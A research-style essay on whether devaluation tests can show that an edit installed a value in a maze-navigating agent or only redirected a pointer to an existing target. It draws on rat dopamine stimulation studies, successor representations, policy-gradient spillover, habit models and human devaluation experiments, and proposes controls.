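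Ten of the stimulated rats then went through devaluation. On three successive days they ate pellets and received an injection that made them ill. Five ate the pellets just before the injection, and the other five ate them about six hours after it. When C next came on, the first five visited the food cup less than the others (P = 0.031, so a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if devaluation had no effect). They also ate fewer pellets in a later test, which checked whether the devaluation had worked.

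A simple habit cannot easily explain this. The rats hardly visited the food cup when the bursts occurred, so the bursts could not have reinforced those visits directly. And if C had only become attractive in general, turning the rats against one food should not have mattered much. The visits seem to have depended on what the rats thought of the pellets at the time of the test.

### Two dopamine regions

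The 2017 experiment used the bursts to link two cues, neither of which the rats valued at the time. Keiflin, Pribut and colleagues (2019), in *Ventral Tegmental Dopamine Neurons Participate in Reward Identity Predictions*, triggered bursts while rats drank sugar water and compared two midbrain regions.

The rats first learned that each of two lights signaled sucrose. The researchers then added a different sound to each light. The sucrose stayed the same, so blocking should have stopped the rats from learning about either sound. With one of the sounds, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the rats drank, in the ventral tegmental area of 20 rats and the substantia nigra of 16. In a later test without sucrose, the ventral tegmental group spent more time at the sucrose port during the sound that had been paired with stimulation than during the other one. The substantia nigra group spent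 little time there during either sound.

Stimulating the substantia nigra could reinforce an action, but it did not teach the rats that the sound meant sucrose. When the rats could poke their noses into a hole to trigger a burst, both groups did so about equally often, so the substantia nigra stimulation was not simply too weak.

Keiflin and colleagues trained new rats to test what the successful learning contained. In 23 rats, stimulating the ventral tegmental area produced the learning about the sound, and in another 24 an unexpectedly large helping of sucrose did. About half of each group then learned to associate sucrose with illness. This devaluation almost entirely abolished the response to the sound in both groups, and the learning produced by stimulation was no less sensitive to it than the learning produced by sucrose. The rats with the illness association spent as much time at the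 port between cues as the others did, so they had not come to dislike the whole chamber. This check serves the same purpose as the black diamonds in the maze.

Devaluation did not significantly change the response to one of the original lights. The rats had had 224 trials with that light, compared with 32 with the sound, and the researchers suggest that the longer training may have made the response automatic. The artificial association was therefore more sensitive to devaluation than an ordinary one in the same animals.

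### How far the parallel goes

The two regions differ much as an installed value differs from a redirected pointer. After stimulation of the ventral tegmental area, the rats' behavior depended on how much they currently liked the sucrose, whereas after stimulation of the substantia nigra they repeated an action with no sign that food affected it.

The two regions are not clean examples of two kinds of edit, however. Keiflin and colleagues did not give the substantia nigra group a devaluation test, and that group had learned no response to the sound, so devaluation would have had nothing to reduce. Rats in the ventral tegmental group also poked their noses for stimulation without any food, so bursts in that region can reinforce an action directly too.

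More importantly, neither experiment gave the rats a new thing to value. They already wanted sugar, and the stimulation connected a new cue to it. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, the experimenters added something like a belief to the rats' existing desire. The nearest equivalent in the maze would be an edit that makes the agent treat a ring as a sign of a red cross. That would be a redirected pointer, because the agent would still value crosses. The dopamine experiments do show that an artificial association can connect with an existing value system, and that devaluation can detect the connection.

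The 2020 follow-up supports this reading. Sharpe and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with eight stimulated rats and eight controls, then tested whether C had become attractive in its own right. One lever turned on C for two seconds and another turned on D. The stimulated rats pressed for C no more than for D, and no more than the control rats did. Both groups pressed more for X, which had come directly before food, so the test could detect a cue that had gained value. Yet the stimulated rats again went to the food port more for C than for D, so the bursts had made the link without making C worth working for.

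Eight bursts may have been too few to give C any value, so Sharpe and colleagues ran a second experiment for which the two explanations predicted opposite results. When rats experience the same pair of neutral cues too many times, they later respond less to the first cue, possibly because they come to treat the second cue on its own as different from the second cue after the first. Stimulation should bring on this decline sooner if the bursts speed up the learning of links, but should make the rats respond more if the bursts add value. With 14 rats in each group, the controls showed the normal response to the first cue and the stimulated rats did not. In a third experiment, with food as the later event, stimulation again created a link without giving the cue value.

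Animals that press a lever to turn on a cue do not normally press less when the food that the cue predicts is devalued. A cue can evidently have a value of its own that does not depend on the food's current value, so a devaluation test detects only value that depends on the outcome.

It is odd that such a crude signal can teach a rat something so specific. In comments on *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, a reviewer pointed out that light activates dopamine neurons as a whole and probably disrupts their precise firing pattern. If that pattern normally determines what the brain learns, it is unclear how artificial bursts could have determined it. Keiflin and colleagues suggest that the burst triggers learning, but that what the rat learns depends on what other brain regions are processing when the dopamine arrives, and so on the rat's surroundings.

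The maze edit is different because the altered activation itself specifies which square the mouse should head for. The dopamine bursts changed what the rats learned and ended before the test, so they are more like a weight edit.

Other work suggests that dopamine may matter more for forming such associations than for using them. In their two-lever experiment, Halbout and colleagues also used a drug to inhibit dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, but this did not significantly change how much devaluation reduced the rats' pressing. So the value that guided the rats' choice must have been available without normal activity in those neurons.

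But dopamine release can reflect a change in worth immediately. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, researchers gave rats unlimited food for 30 minutes. The rats' dopamine response to a food cue fell at once, but their response to the food itself didn't change. The first finding fits the idea that devaluation changes how an animal evaluates a cue before the animal can relearn what the cue means. The second is a problem for the idea that a single number in the brain, or in a network, represents how much an outcome is worth.

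### Small groups and food-cup visits

The 2017 devaluation result comes from a comparison of two groups of five rats, so one or two unusual animals could have changed it substantially. Keiflin and colleagues used more rats and reached a similar conclusion, but their result for the stimulated group on its own was only just significant (P = 0.046). The two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

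The other problem, which testing more rats would not solve, is that both experiments measured visits to the place where food arrives. The experimenters decided when each cue came on, and the rats did not have to choose between actions. Such a visit may be closer to the pigeon's pecking than to a decision about what to do.

In the experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, a full meal reduced the second of two actions in a sequence but not the first. Illness straight after drinking sucrose had the same effect in a study of 16 thirsty rats by Balleine and colleagues. In a second experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again after the illness reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. The researchers conclude that a Pavlovian process influences actions close to the food, while actions further away depend on the value the animal has learned from tasting it.

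The dopamine experiments show that devaluation can weaken a response based on an artificial association. But the response was visiting the food cup, which is as close to the food as a response can get, so it may have been Pavlovian. Devaluation did change a chosen action in the lever experiments, though the rats had learned that action in the ordinary way. For an edited agent to give up its target, devaluation would have to change an action that was both chosen and dependent on something artificial.

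In the maze, the turn at the fork is more like the first action in Balleine's sequence, and the last step onto the ring is more like a visit to the food cup. A count of arrivals would treat an agent that turned towards the ring but stopped one square short the same as an agent that never set out for it. Only the agent that never set out would have changed its choice of route, so a fall in turns towards the ring is better evidence of an installed value than a fall in arrivals alone.

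## The view that abandonment can occur without a value

A skeptic can doubt that the devalued copy has lost a value, even if it turns away at the fork while its control carries on. The copy may have turned without planning, and perhaps without ever having valued rings.

### Stored predictions

An agent with a successor representation keeps its predictions about where it will go apart from its estimates of what each place is worth. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write the value of taking action *a* in state *s* as

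*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over all states *s*′. *R*(*s*′) is the reward in state *s*′, and *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the number of future visits to *s*′ that the agent expects, with later visits counting for less. If the discount is 0.9 per step, a visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit on the step after that as 0.9, then 0.81, and so on.

Suppose a left turn at the fork takes the agent to a ring in three steps, and a right turn takes it to a black diamond in five. Its stored predictions are 0.9² = 0.81 for the ring and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 for the diamond. If it rates each object at 1, and we ignore the small cost of each step, turning left is worth 0.81 and turning right is worth 0.66, so it goes left. After its bad experiences in the separate room, *R*(ring) drops from 1 to −1. Back at the fork, turning left is now worth −0.81, so the agent goes right.

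The agent has changed one number and repeated a multiplication. A planner would have worked through the consequences of a left turn step by step. An agent that had stored only the final value of turning left, 0.81, would have kept turning left until it reached the penalty at the end of the route.

The same shortcut weakens some of the other evidence for planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) divides classic maze experiments into those that change rewards and those that change where actions lead. Devaluation changes rewards, and so does the experiment Shea and colleagues cited, in which rats explored a maze without food and later found food there. Those rats may therefore also have used stored predictions.

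An experiment can tell stored predictions from planning only by changing where actions lead. Carvalho and colleagues describe one that Momennejad and colleagues (2017) ran on people. The participants first learned two sequences of pictures. Picture 1 led to picture 3 and then to picture 5, which paid $10. Picture 2 led to picture 4 and then to picture 6, which paid $1. Next, they saw only the later parts of the sequences. In one condition the payoffs had swapped, so picture 5 paid $1 and picture 6 paid $10. In the other condition the links had swapped, so picture 3 led to picture 6 and picture 4 led to picture 5. Finally, they chose between pictures 1 and 2. Picture 2 was now the better choice in both conditions.

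Researchers have traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of planning, according to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. But an agent that relies on stored predictions should switch to picture 2 only if the payoffs have changed. If the links have changed, it still predicts that picture 1 leads to picture 5, because it has had no chance to see picture 1 again and correct that prediction.

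The participants adapted to both changes, but significantly better to the changed payoffs. They might have learned about payoffs faster than about links, so the researchers ran another experiment in which people chose their own path. In one condition, only the payoffs changed, but the new high payoff was somewhere that people had learned not to go. Stored predictions give such a place almost no weight. People did about as well as they had with changed links, and significantly worse than with an ordinary change in payoffs. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with stored predictions. Carvalho and colleagues mention another explanation for the partial success with changed links. People may have learned which states go together, so that a new fact about one state also revised their predictions about the other.

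In a follow-up study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 alcohol drinkers in a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted well when rewards changed, but when links changed, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. This fits stored predictions even better than the 2017 result did. However, they also adapted well to new rewards in places they had rarely visited. The researchers favor the explanation that people store predictions about where they would end up if they moved at random, but they can't rule out a planner that learns about rewards faster than about links.

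This limits what a devaluation test can show about planning, but it weakens claims about value much less. The agent at the fork changed its choice because *R*(ring) changed, so it does have a value system. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, likewise treat expected value and explicit planning as separate.

The formula does show a more serious problem, which is that an agent can abandon rings without ever having valued them. An installed value is an edit to *R*, which might raise *R*(ring) from 0 to 1. A redirected pointer can be an edit to *M*, which makes the agent predict a red cross at the end of the left turn when there is only a ring. If crosses are worth 1, both edits make turning left worth 0.81. But the redirected agent may still predict the ring as well, which makes no difference as long as *R*(ring) is 0. Once penalties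 have lowered *R*(ring) to −1, turning left is worth 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, and the agent goes right to the diamond.

Devaluing crosses lowers the value of turning left to −0.81 for the redirected agent but leaves it at 0.81 for the agent with an installed value, so the test distinguishes the two cases.

### Penalties that spread through shared weights

Pursuit can also fall in an agent that has no ratings at all. Many agents learn by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if good rewards followed it and less likely if bad ones did. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, each action changes the network's parameters *θ* by

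Δ*θ* = *αG* ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*, *G* is the total reward that followed, and *α* sets the step size. The gradient ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*) gives the rate at which the action's log-probability changes with each parameter.

Suppose the agent steps onto a ring in the separate room and *G* = −1. The same parameters also determine what it does at a fork *f* in the maze. To first order, the log-probability of making turn *b* at the fork changes by

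Δlog *π*(*b* | *f*) ≈ ∇log *π*(*b* | *f*) · Δ*θ* = −*α* ∇log *π*(*b* | *f*) · ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*)

The product of the two gradients is positive if, on balance, the parameters that favor stepping onto the ring in the room also favor the turn at the fork. In that case the penalty makes the turn less likely, even though the agent has no rating of rings. Where the turn leads matters only insofar as it affects this product. *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning* (Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani, 2021) uses the same kind of product, known as the neural tangent kernel, to calculate how training in some states changes the policy in states the agent has not visited.

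A policy that can only go forward or back is enough to show the effect. Each feature of the scene has a weight, and the probability of going forward is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is the sum of the weights for the features present. The room has the features "ring in view" and "bare room", and the fork has "ring in view" and "fork". At first the agent goes forward 50% of the time in the room and 82% of the time at the fork. With *α* = 0.1, one penalty for stepping forward onto a ring lowers the weight for "ring in view" by 0.05, which reduces the probability of going forward at the fork from 82% to 81.3%. After twenty such penalties, it is about 51%.

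In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of spillover in language models updated with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question instead of learning an estimate of value. They took eight answers to each math problem, made one update that favored the right answers and penalized the wrong ones, and measured how the probability of the right answers changed. In one of the three models, right answers became less likely for a significant share of the problems. Without the penalties, the probability of right answers generally rose much more.

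Gains were smallest on problems where the wrong answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the model's internal representations of right and wrong answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for models that use search tools, and adds that penalties for responses the model rarely gives have more influence. Likewise, a penalty changes the tiny policy's weights more when going forward was unlikely. On some problems, though, spillover from the penalties made the right answers more likely.

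*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in agents that choose actions by their learned values, a single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10% of states in a few Atari games. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) traces such changes largely to the same kind of overlap between gradients. Scattered changes like these would mostly add noise to a devaluation test, though. The spillover would look like a lost value only if it consistently made the agent less likely to go to rings.

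The separate-room procedure gives some protection, because the ring appears on the agent's square whatever the agent has just done. If the tiny policy moves forward with probability *p*, a penalty after a forward move changes the weight for "ring in view" by −*α*(1 − *p*), and a penalty after a backward move changes it by +*αp*. The average change is −*αp*(1 − *p*) + *α*(1 − *p*)*p* = 0. Only chance effects remain, and these should average out if the researchers use several pairs of copies.

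However, an agent that learns only by policy gradient would, on average, learn nothing from these penalties. Researchers might therefore let it step onto rings by choice, but this would bring the spillover back. Some networks also have a second output that predicts future reward and shares layers with the policy. The penalties do change this prediction, and the resulting changes to the shared layers could alter the policy even if the policy never uses the prediction.

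Two controls can expose spillover. The first is a similar-looking target, such as a green ring, that the agent has also learned to fetch. Both copies should touch green rings in the room without penalty. An agent that rates each object separately can then learn that green rings are harmless, even if its dislike of blue rings spreads to them at first. In the simple update above, a contact with *G* = 0 changes nothing, so the spillover would persist. If the devalued copy avoids green rings as much as blue ones, the fall in pursuit may have little to do with what blue rings are worth.

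The other control is a distant fork where the turn towards a blue ring leads to a diamond. The researchers seal the ring behind a wall, so the agent can see it but not reach it. The ring's worth should therefore not affect whether the agent goes for the diamond. Spillover could still make the agent less likely to take that turn, because the fork looks much like one that leads to a ring.

Penalties can also reduce tendencies that merely accompany them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated policy whose reward depended on the quality of its actions. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common and those that correlated negatively became less common, although the traits themselves did not affect the reward. If penalties in the room tend to come when the agent is heading for an object, it may become less inclined to head for any object.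 The diamonds in the original design should reveal this effect.

### A corrected mistake

Imagine that the woman with the misprinted map follows it to what she thinks is her favorite restaurant, has a terrible meal, and then notices the name over the door. She won't go back to that address, but she likes her favorite restaurant as much as ever and has only lost a false belief about where it is.

A redirected agent could make the same discovery. Suppose the edit makes it register a red cross wherever there is a blue ring. Crosses have always earned it a point, but now an apparent cross loses it a point. It could lower its rating of crosses, or it could stop mistaking rings for crosses. If it stops mistaking them, it will also stop going to rings, and anyone who looked only at its behavior after the devaluation would think it had lost a value.

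Miller and colleagues give an example in which a change in an agent's beliefs changes where it goes, while the value it places on the reward stays the same. In a T-shaped maze, which arm holds the reward depends on the context, and a colored cue shows which context applies. An agent that keeps track of its own uncertainty looks at the cue first and then goes to the arm with the reward. Miller and colleagues also point out that two different states can look the same, so an agent needs further evidence to tell them apart. The edit could make rings and crosses look alike to the agent, and the penalty would then give it evidence to tell them apart.

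Animals seem to make similar inferences. Carvalho and colleagues describe a theory in which an animal that has a surprising experience may assign it to a new context instead of revising what it learned in the old one. This would explain why a response that has died out can return when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response. An agent that learned this way might conclude that the "crosses" in the room are a different kind of thing from the crosses it knows.

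The control copy could also correct the mistake, because its rings carry no penalty but don't earn the point it expects from a cross. If both copies stop going to rings, the devaluation sensitivity will be close to zero, and only comparing the control's behavior before and after its time in the room will show what happened. The devalued copy may well learn faster, because it expects +1 and gets −1, a gap of two points instead of one. The resulting difference between the copies could look like the effect of devaluation.

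Researchers can usually keep the agent from correcting a redirected pointer by leaving an activation edit off while the agent is in the room. The agent then sees the ring as a ring and has no mistake to correct. The mistake returns when the researchers switch the edit on for the test. Corrected pointers are therefore mainly a problem for weight edits.

### What the arms and controls can still separate

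The four patterns from the two arms would identify a corrected pointer but not spillover, because spillover from penalties for rings can look just like an installed value. Adding the sealed-off ring makes it possible to tell all three apart. The last column of the table shows how often the agent should take the turn that leads to a diamond after rings are devalued.

| Why the agent stopped going to rings | Pursuit of rings after devaluing rings | Pursuit of rings after devaluing crosses | Turn towards a sealed-off ring that leads to a diamond |
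|---|---|---|---|
| It lost an installed value | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Penalties spread through shared weights | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| It corrected a redirected pointer | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |

These predictions assume that penalties for crosses do not spread to rings and that the agent can tell the sealed-off ring is out of reach.

A fall in both arms does not prove that the agent corrected a mistake, since the original design allowed for other explanations. If researchers can decode the position of crosses from the network's activations, they can check whether the activations still encode a cross at the ring's position after the edited agent's time in the room. If they do, the agent has not corrected the mistake.

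Stored predictions do not need their own row, because an agent that uses them has values. To show that the agent also plans, researchers would have to change where the turns lead. They could start the agent beyond the fork, let it learn that each corridor now leads to the other's object, and then test it at the fork. Only an agent that can combine the new links with its older knowledge should change its turn.

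One form of spillover would pass every test in the table. Suppose the network has a feature that is active only when a move leads to a ring, and the penalties weaken that feature's influence on the policy. The agent would then avoid turns that lead to rings, ignore rings it cannot reach, and be unaffected by penalties for crosses. This is hard to distinguish from losing a value. In successor features, the name Carvalho and colleagues use for a version of the successor representation, the agent predicts which features it will encounter and multiplies each prediction by a weight that expresses how much it prefers that feature. The ring feature's influence on the policy plays the same role as the weight on rings. A skeptic could still call the change spillover, but that would only explain how the agent came to value rings less.

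## The view that persistence can occur despite a value

Suppose the copy with devalued rings keeps fetching them as often as its control does. A psychologist who saw this in a rat would usually call the behavior a habit, a response that no longer depends on the value of its outcome. The corresponding conclusion is that the edited agent has a redirected pointer.

A devaluation test identifies habits only by elimination. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that an animal may ignore devaluation because it is confused, has not yet learned what leads to what, or is trying things out after noticing that the food has stopped. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, add that the test cannot distinguish strong habits from weak planning. An agent could even persist after devaluation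 despite having an installed value.

### Habits built by repetition

The best model of a habit in the strict sense comes from Miller and colleagues. Older models treat a habit as a stored value, which reward raises and the agent later uses without thinking about the outcome. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that reward drives this learning throughout, which makes it an odd model for behavior that doesn't depend on outcomes. In Miller and colleagues' model, as Watson and colleagues describe it, stored values and planning both belong to goal-directed control, while a habit grows because the agent repeats an action, whether or not it is rewarded.

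Gillan and colleagues' results fit this. They gave 90 people a task much like Dezfouli and colleagues' slot-machine task, then made one of two types of coin worthless. People who had planned more while learning were more sensitive to the devaluation. People's tendency to repeat rewarded choices was unrelated to their sensitivity.

*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on repetition. Sixty people had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a light in one of four positions. Sometimes two lights came on, and people could choose either the one that paid off 80% of the time or the one that paid off 20% of the time. In some blocks, the lights followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. When the sequence led to the worse light, people chose the better one less often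 than in blocks without a sequence.

The researchers measured the habit strength of an action, *R*, as the share of occasions on which a person had followed the previous two actions with that one. In the simplest version of their model, the probability of choosing the better light is

*P* = σ(*θ*₁Δ*Q* + *θ*₂Δ*R*)

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), Δ*Q* is the difference between the two options in learned reward, and Δ*R* is the difference in habit strength. The weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ vary from person to person. Models with the repetition term fitted people's choices better than models that learned only from reward.

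The formula also shows how an agent can persist even after its value system has registered a goal's drop in value. At the fork in the earlier example, turning left towards a ring is worth 0.81 and turning right towards a diamond is worth 0.66. If the agent has turned left on 90 of its last 100 visits, then Δ*R* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With weights of 2 on value and 5 on habit, it turns left 99% of the time. If the ring's worth then drops from 1 to −1, turning left is worth −0.81, but the agent still turns left 74% of the time. With a weight of 10 on habit, it would still turn left more than 99% of the time.

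Watson and colleagues noted a lack of direct evidence for Miller and colleagues' model, but a study in mice now provides some. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025), mice heard a sound and went left or right for a reward. In one region at the back of the striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse moved, and rose more when the sound had not predicted that movement. The size of the reward made no significant difference to this response.

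When the researchers triggered this dopamine artificially as the mice chose, the mice became more likely to make the same choice later. Yet they showed no preference for a place where they received the stimulation. The researchers had apparently strengthened a response without making anything more attractive, which is closer to a redirected pointer than anything in the rat experiments with light. In their computer model, a system that learned only by repetition could not learn the task. A reward-based system had to find the right responses before the repetition-based system could take them over. Models like this one predict that such responses would survive devaluation, but the researchers did not measure this in the mice.

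A habit of this kind probably doesn't explain why an agent persists straight after an edit, because the agent has no history of going to rings, though the edit might set off an old habit of going to crosses. Many training methods, including REINFORCE, also don't strengthen actions just because the agent repeats them. But an agent that learns by imitating recorded behavior does pick up whatever is frequent in the recordings.

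### A devaluation that did not work

If persistence comes from habit, it should grow with practice, as it does in rats. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in people. After one day of pressing keys for snacks, people pressed less for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, but after three days they kept pressing for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits through extra practice and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks. They had either 2 or 33 practice trials with each warning signal, after which the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The students then pressed much less to avoid the shock that could no longer come (an average reduction of 74%, against 2% for the other shock), and the extra practice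 made no significant difference. The second experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per signal. In the third, 43 people earned pictures of coins, some of which later lost their value, and had to respond within a second. They did about equally well with signals they had seen 32 times and signals they had seen 160 times.

The last two experiments followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure closely, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In Amsterdam, the group with more training had pressed the keys 11,407 times on average before the test, and the group with less training had pressed them 2,105 times. In both cities, people pressed less for the snack they had filled up on, and the amount of training did not affect how much less.

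De Wit and colleagues warn that even more training might have produced habits. People kept pressing for devalued outcomes to some extent in all five experiments, especially the two with snacks. But this did not increase with practice, so something other than habit may have caused it.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many people in such experiments still want the snack, since they don't have to eat it while full and may want to save it for later. Two other teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, had also found no effect of training length, but most of their participants hardly adjusted to the devaluation. Both teams concluded that a single day of training had been enough to form habits.

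To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 participants pressed keys to earn gold and diamonds, in two blocks on one day or twelve blocks over three days. They then received a message that gold would now reduce their money. They rated how pleasant they found gold and diamonds, then took a test without reward. The length of training again had no significant effect on how selectively they cut back on key presses.

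The best statistical fit divided the participants into two groups, although the researchers had predicted a single group, all sensitive to the devaluation. The sensitive group, of 71 people, cut back sharply on pressing for gold. Most of the other 36 also cut back, but by less. The sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people with long training but only 31 of the 55 with brief training, the opposite of what would be expected if longer training had formed habits.

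The 36 less sensitive people also rated gold as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some of them had missed or misunderstood the message. Across all participants, the more people preferred diamonds to gold after the message, the more selectively they cut back (a rank correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed the data from the two snack experiments. People whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen less, relative to the other snack, tended to adjust their pressing less, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues'. Changes in hunger did not predict who persisted.

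These correlations are modest, and the researchers had not planned the analyses in advance. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's rankings, so weak devaluation is unlikely to explain all the persistence. The experiment also had no comparison group that ate snacks, and reading a message may prompt more deliberate thought than being full does. Still, the devaluation worked on average in all three datasets, since people rated gold far below diamonds after the message and the average rating of the devalued snack fell in both snack experiments. Average ratings can therefore show that a devaluation worked even when it failed for some people.

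Researchers who train several copies of an edited agent should therefore apply the manipulation check to each copy. If only the copies that still prefer rings to diamonds persist, the penalties probably did not work on them. If copies persist equally whether they now rank rings high or low, a redirected pointer is more likely.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also noticed that some participants never pressed for gold during the test but still ended up in the less sensitive group, because they had pressed so little during training that their pressing could hardly drop. The same could happen with a weak edit. If the control copy reaches rings in only 10% of episodes, the devaluation sensitivity cannot exceed 0.10.

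### A different situation

Even an agent that passes the manipulation check may persist for reasons other than habit. Someone who falls ill from the tap water on holiday may refuse it for the rest of the trip but drink from the tap again at home. She still remembers the illness and cares about it, but she doesn't see it as evidence about the water at home.

In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated an agent that makes the same kind of inference. It chooses every action by planning and has no habits. It sorts its experiences into situations, using clues such as the surroundings and whether there is a lever, and learns what leads to what separately for each situation.

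The agent first had 30 trials in which pressing a lever led to a pellet, and eating the pellet led to a pleasant outcome worth +1. Then, in 15 trials without the lever, eating a pellet led to illness, worth −3. For control agents, the pellets and the illness came separately. The agent pressed the lever less than the controls did when everything took place in the same surroundings, but just as much when the illness occurred somewhere else. In that case it had assigned the illness to a different situation, so when it planned with the lever present, it still predicted that pellets would lead to the pleasant outcome.

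Yet when the researchers offered the agent a pellet without the lever, it refused, even in the surroundings where it had learned to press. Without the lever, the offer looked more like the trials that had ended in illness. Bouton and colleagues had found that real rats also kept working for a food they refused. Psychologists had taken this behavior as evidence against planning, but the agent chose its actions only by planning.

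Longer training had a similar effect. After 60 trials of lever pressing instead of 30, the agent persisted even though everything had happened in one place. A bad pellet is more surprising after a long run of good ones, so the agent was more likely to infer that it was in a new situation. Rats' persistence after extensive training, the best-known evidence that they form habits, could therefore arise without habits.

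Garrett and colleagues do not deny that habits exist, and their explanation has gaps. It works less well when experimenters devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill, because the animal is still full during the test and should recognize the situation. It also does not easily explain why animals sometimes keep pressing a lever after pressing no longer affects whether food arrives.

The ring experiment is open to this problem because the devaluation room looks nothing like the maze. A copy could refuse a ring in the small room used for the manipulation check and still fetch rings in the maze, because only the small room resembles the place where rings were bad. The check should therefore resemble the final test as closely as possible. Researchers could also devalue rings in a series of rooms that look more and more like the maze. If the agent stops fetching rings in the maze as the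 resemblance grows, it had been treating the original room and the maze as different situations.

### A worth not yet connected to the action

Rats can also keep working for a food they have come to dislike until they taste it again. In some of Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, rats learned to work for sugar water and then became ill after drinking it. They kept working for it in a later test unless they had tasted it again since the illness. The illness had made the sugar water unpleasant, but the rats apparently had to taste it to find that out. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. The effect may not have been noticeable in Adams and Dickinson's experiment because they paired the pellets with illness several times, so the rats encountered the pellets again after first becoming ill.

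Hunger works in a similar way. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats trained while hungry did not press less when they were no longer hungry, unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. The size of this effect depended on how long the rats had trained.

But rats do not always need to experience an outcome again. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts these results with an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, in which a stick popped out whenever rats were about to get a squirt of very salty water. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely short of salt. The next time the stick appeared, without any salt water, the rats ran over and gnawed at it, even though they had never tasted the salt water while they needed salt. The two results may be compatible, because gnawing at a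 signal is a Pavlovian response and pressing a lever for sugar water is not.

Something similar to incentive learning can happen in an artificial agent that stores a value for every move. Suppose the ring is three steps from the fork, so that the stored values along the route are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In the separate room the agent learns that a ring is worth −1, but this changes none of the three numbers. If it could then learn during trips through the maze, updating each move from the value of the next, the first complete trip would correct only the last number, the second would correct the middle one, and the third would correct the value of the turn at the fork. In a test with frozen weights, the agent can't learn from these trips, so it turns towards the ring because its value system still holds the old, high value for that turn.

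Before freezing the agent, researchers could let it replay recorded trips so that it can adjust to the ring's new worth. The replay would have to use that new worth in place of any recorded reward, because the recorded rewards would otherwise restore the old value.

### A worth that experience cannot lower

An edit might also install a value that no experience can change. Gillan and colleagues' coin game shows what this would mean. Each choice cost 1¢ and could lead to a coin worth 25¢. Once a player's container for one type of coin was full, further coins of that type were worthless, but each choice still cost 1¢, so any choice that could earn only those coins wasted a cent.

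In the reverse case, the coins keep their worth but each choice costs more. If a choice earns a coin half the time, it brings in 12.5¢ on average. A sensible player would still play at 5¢ or 10¢ a choice but would stop at 15¢, even though she would like the coins as much as before.

Suppose an edit fixes the worth of a ring at 3 points in a part of the network that training cannot affect, as can happen when the edit holds an activation constant. Penalties in the separate room teach the agent that touching a ring loses it *c* points, but the ring's worth stays at 3. If *c* is 1, a ring is still worth 2 points overall, more than the 1 point for a diamond, so the agent keeps going for rings. The edit has installed a value, but the devaluation test would show almost no drop in pursuit, and researchers would probably conclude that the edit had redirected a pointer. No experiment appears to have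 tested this possibility in a network.

Varying the penalty *c* could reveal the difference. At the same fork as before, turning left is worth 0.81 × (3 − *c*) and turning right is worth 0.66. Suppose the agent turns left with probability σ(3*d*), where *d* is the value of turning left minus the value of turning right. The last column shows an agent whose edit makes it turn left 95% of the time without evaluating either option.

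| Penalty for touching a ring | Turns left: worth fixed at 3 | Turns left: no evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 99% | 95% |
| 1 point | 95% | 95% |
| 2 points | 61% | 95% |
| 3 points | 12% | 95% |
| 4 points | 1% | 95% |

The two agents behave identically at a penalty of one point but are easy to tell apart at three. An agent with an ordinary installed value would turn left only about 1% of the time once its rating of rings had fallen to −1 after one-point penalties.

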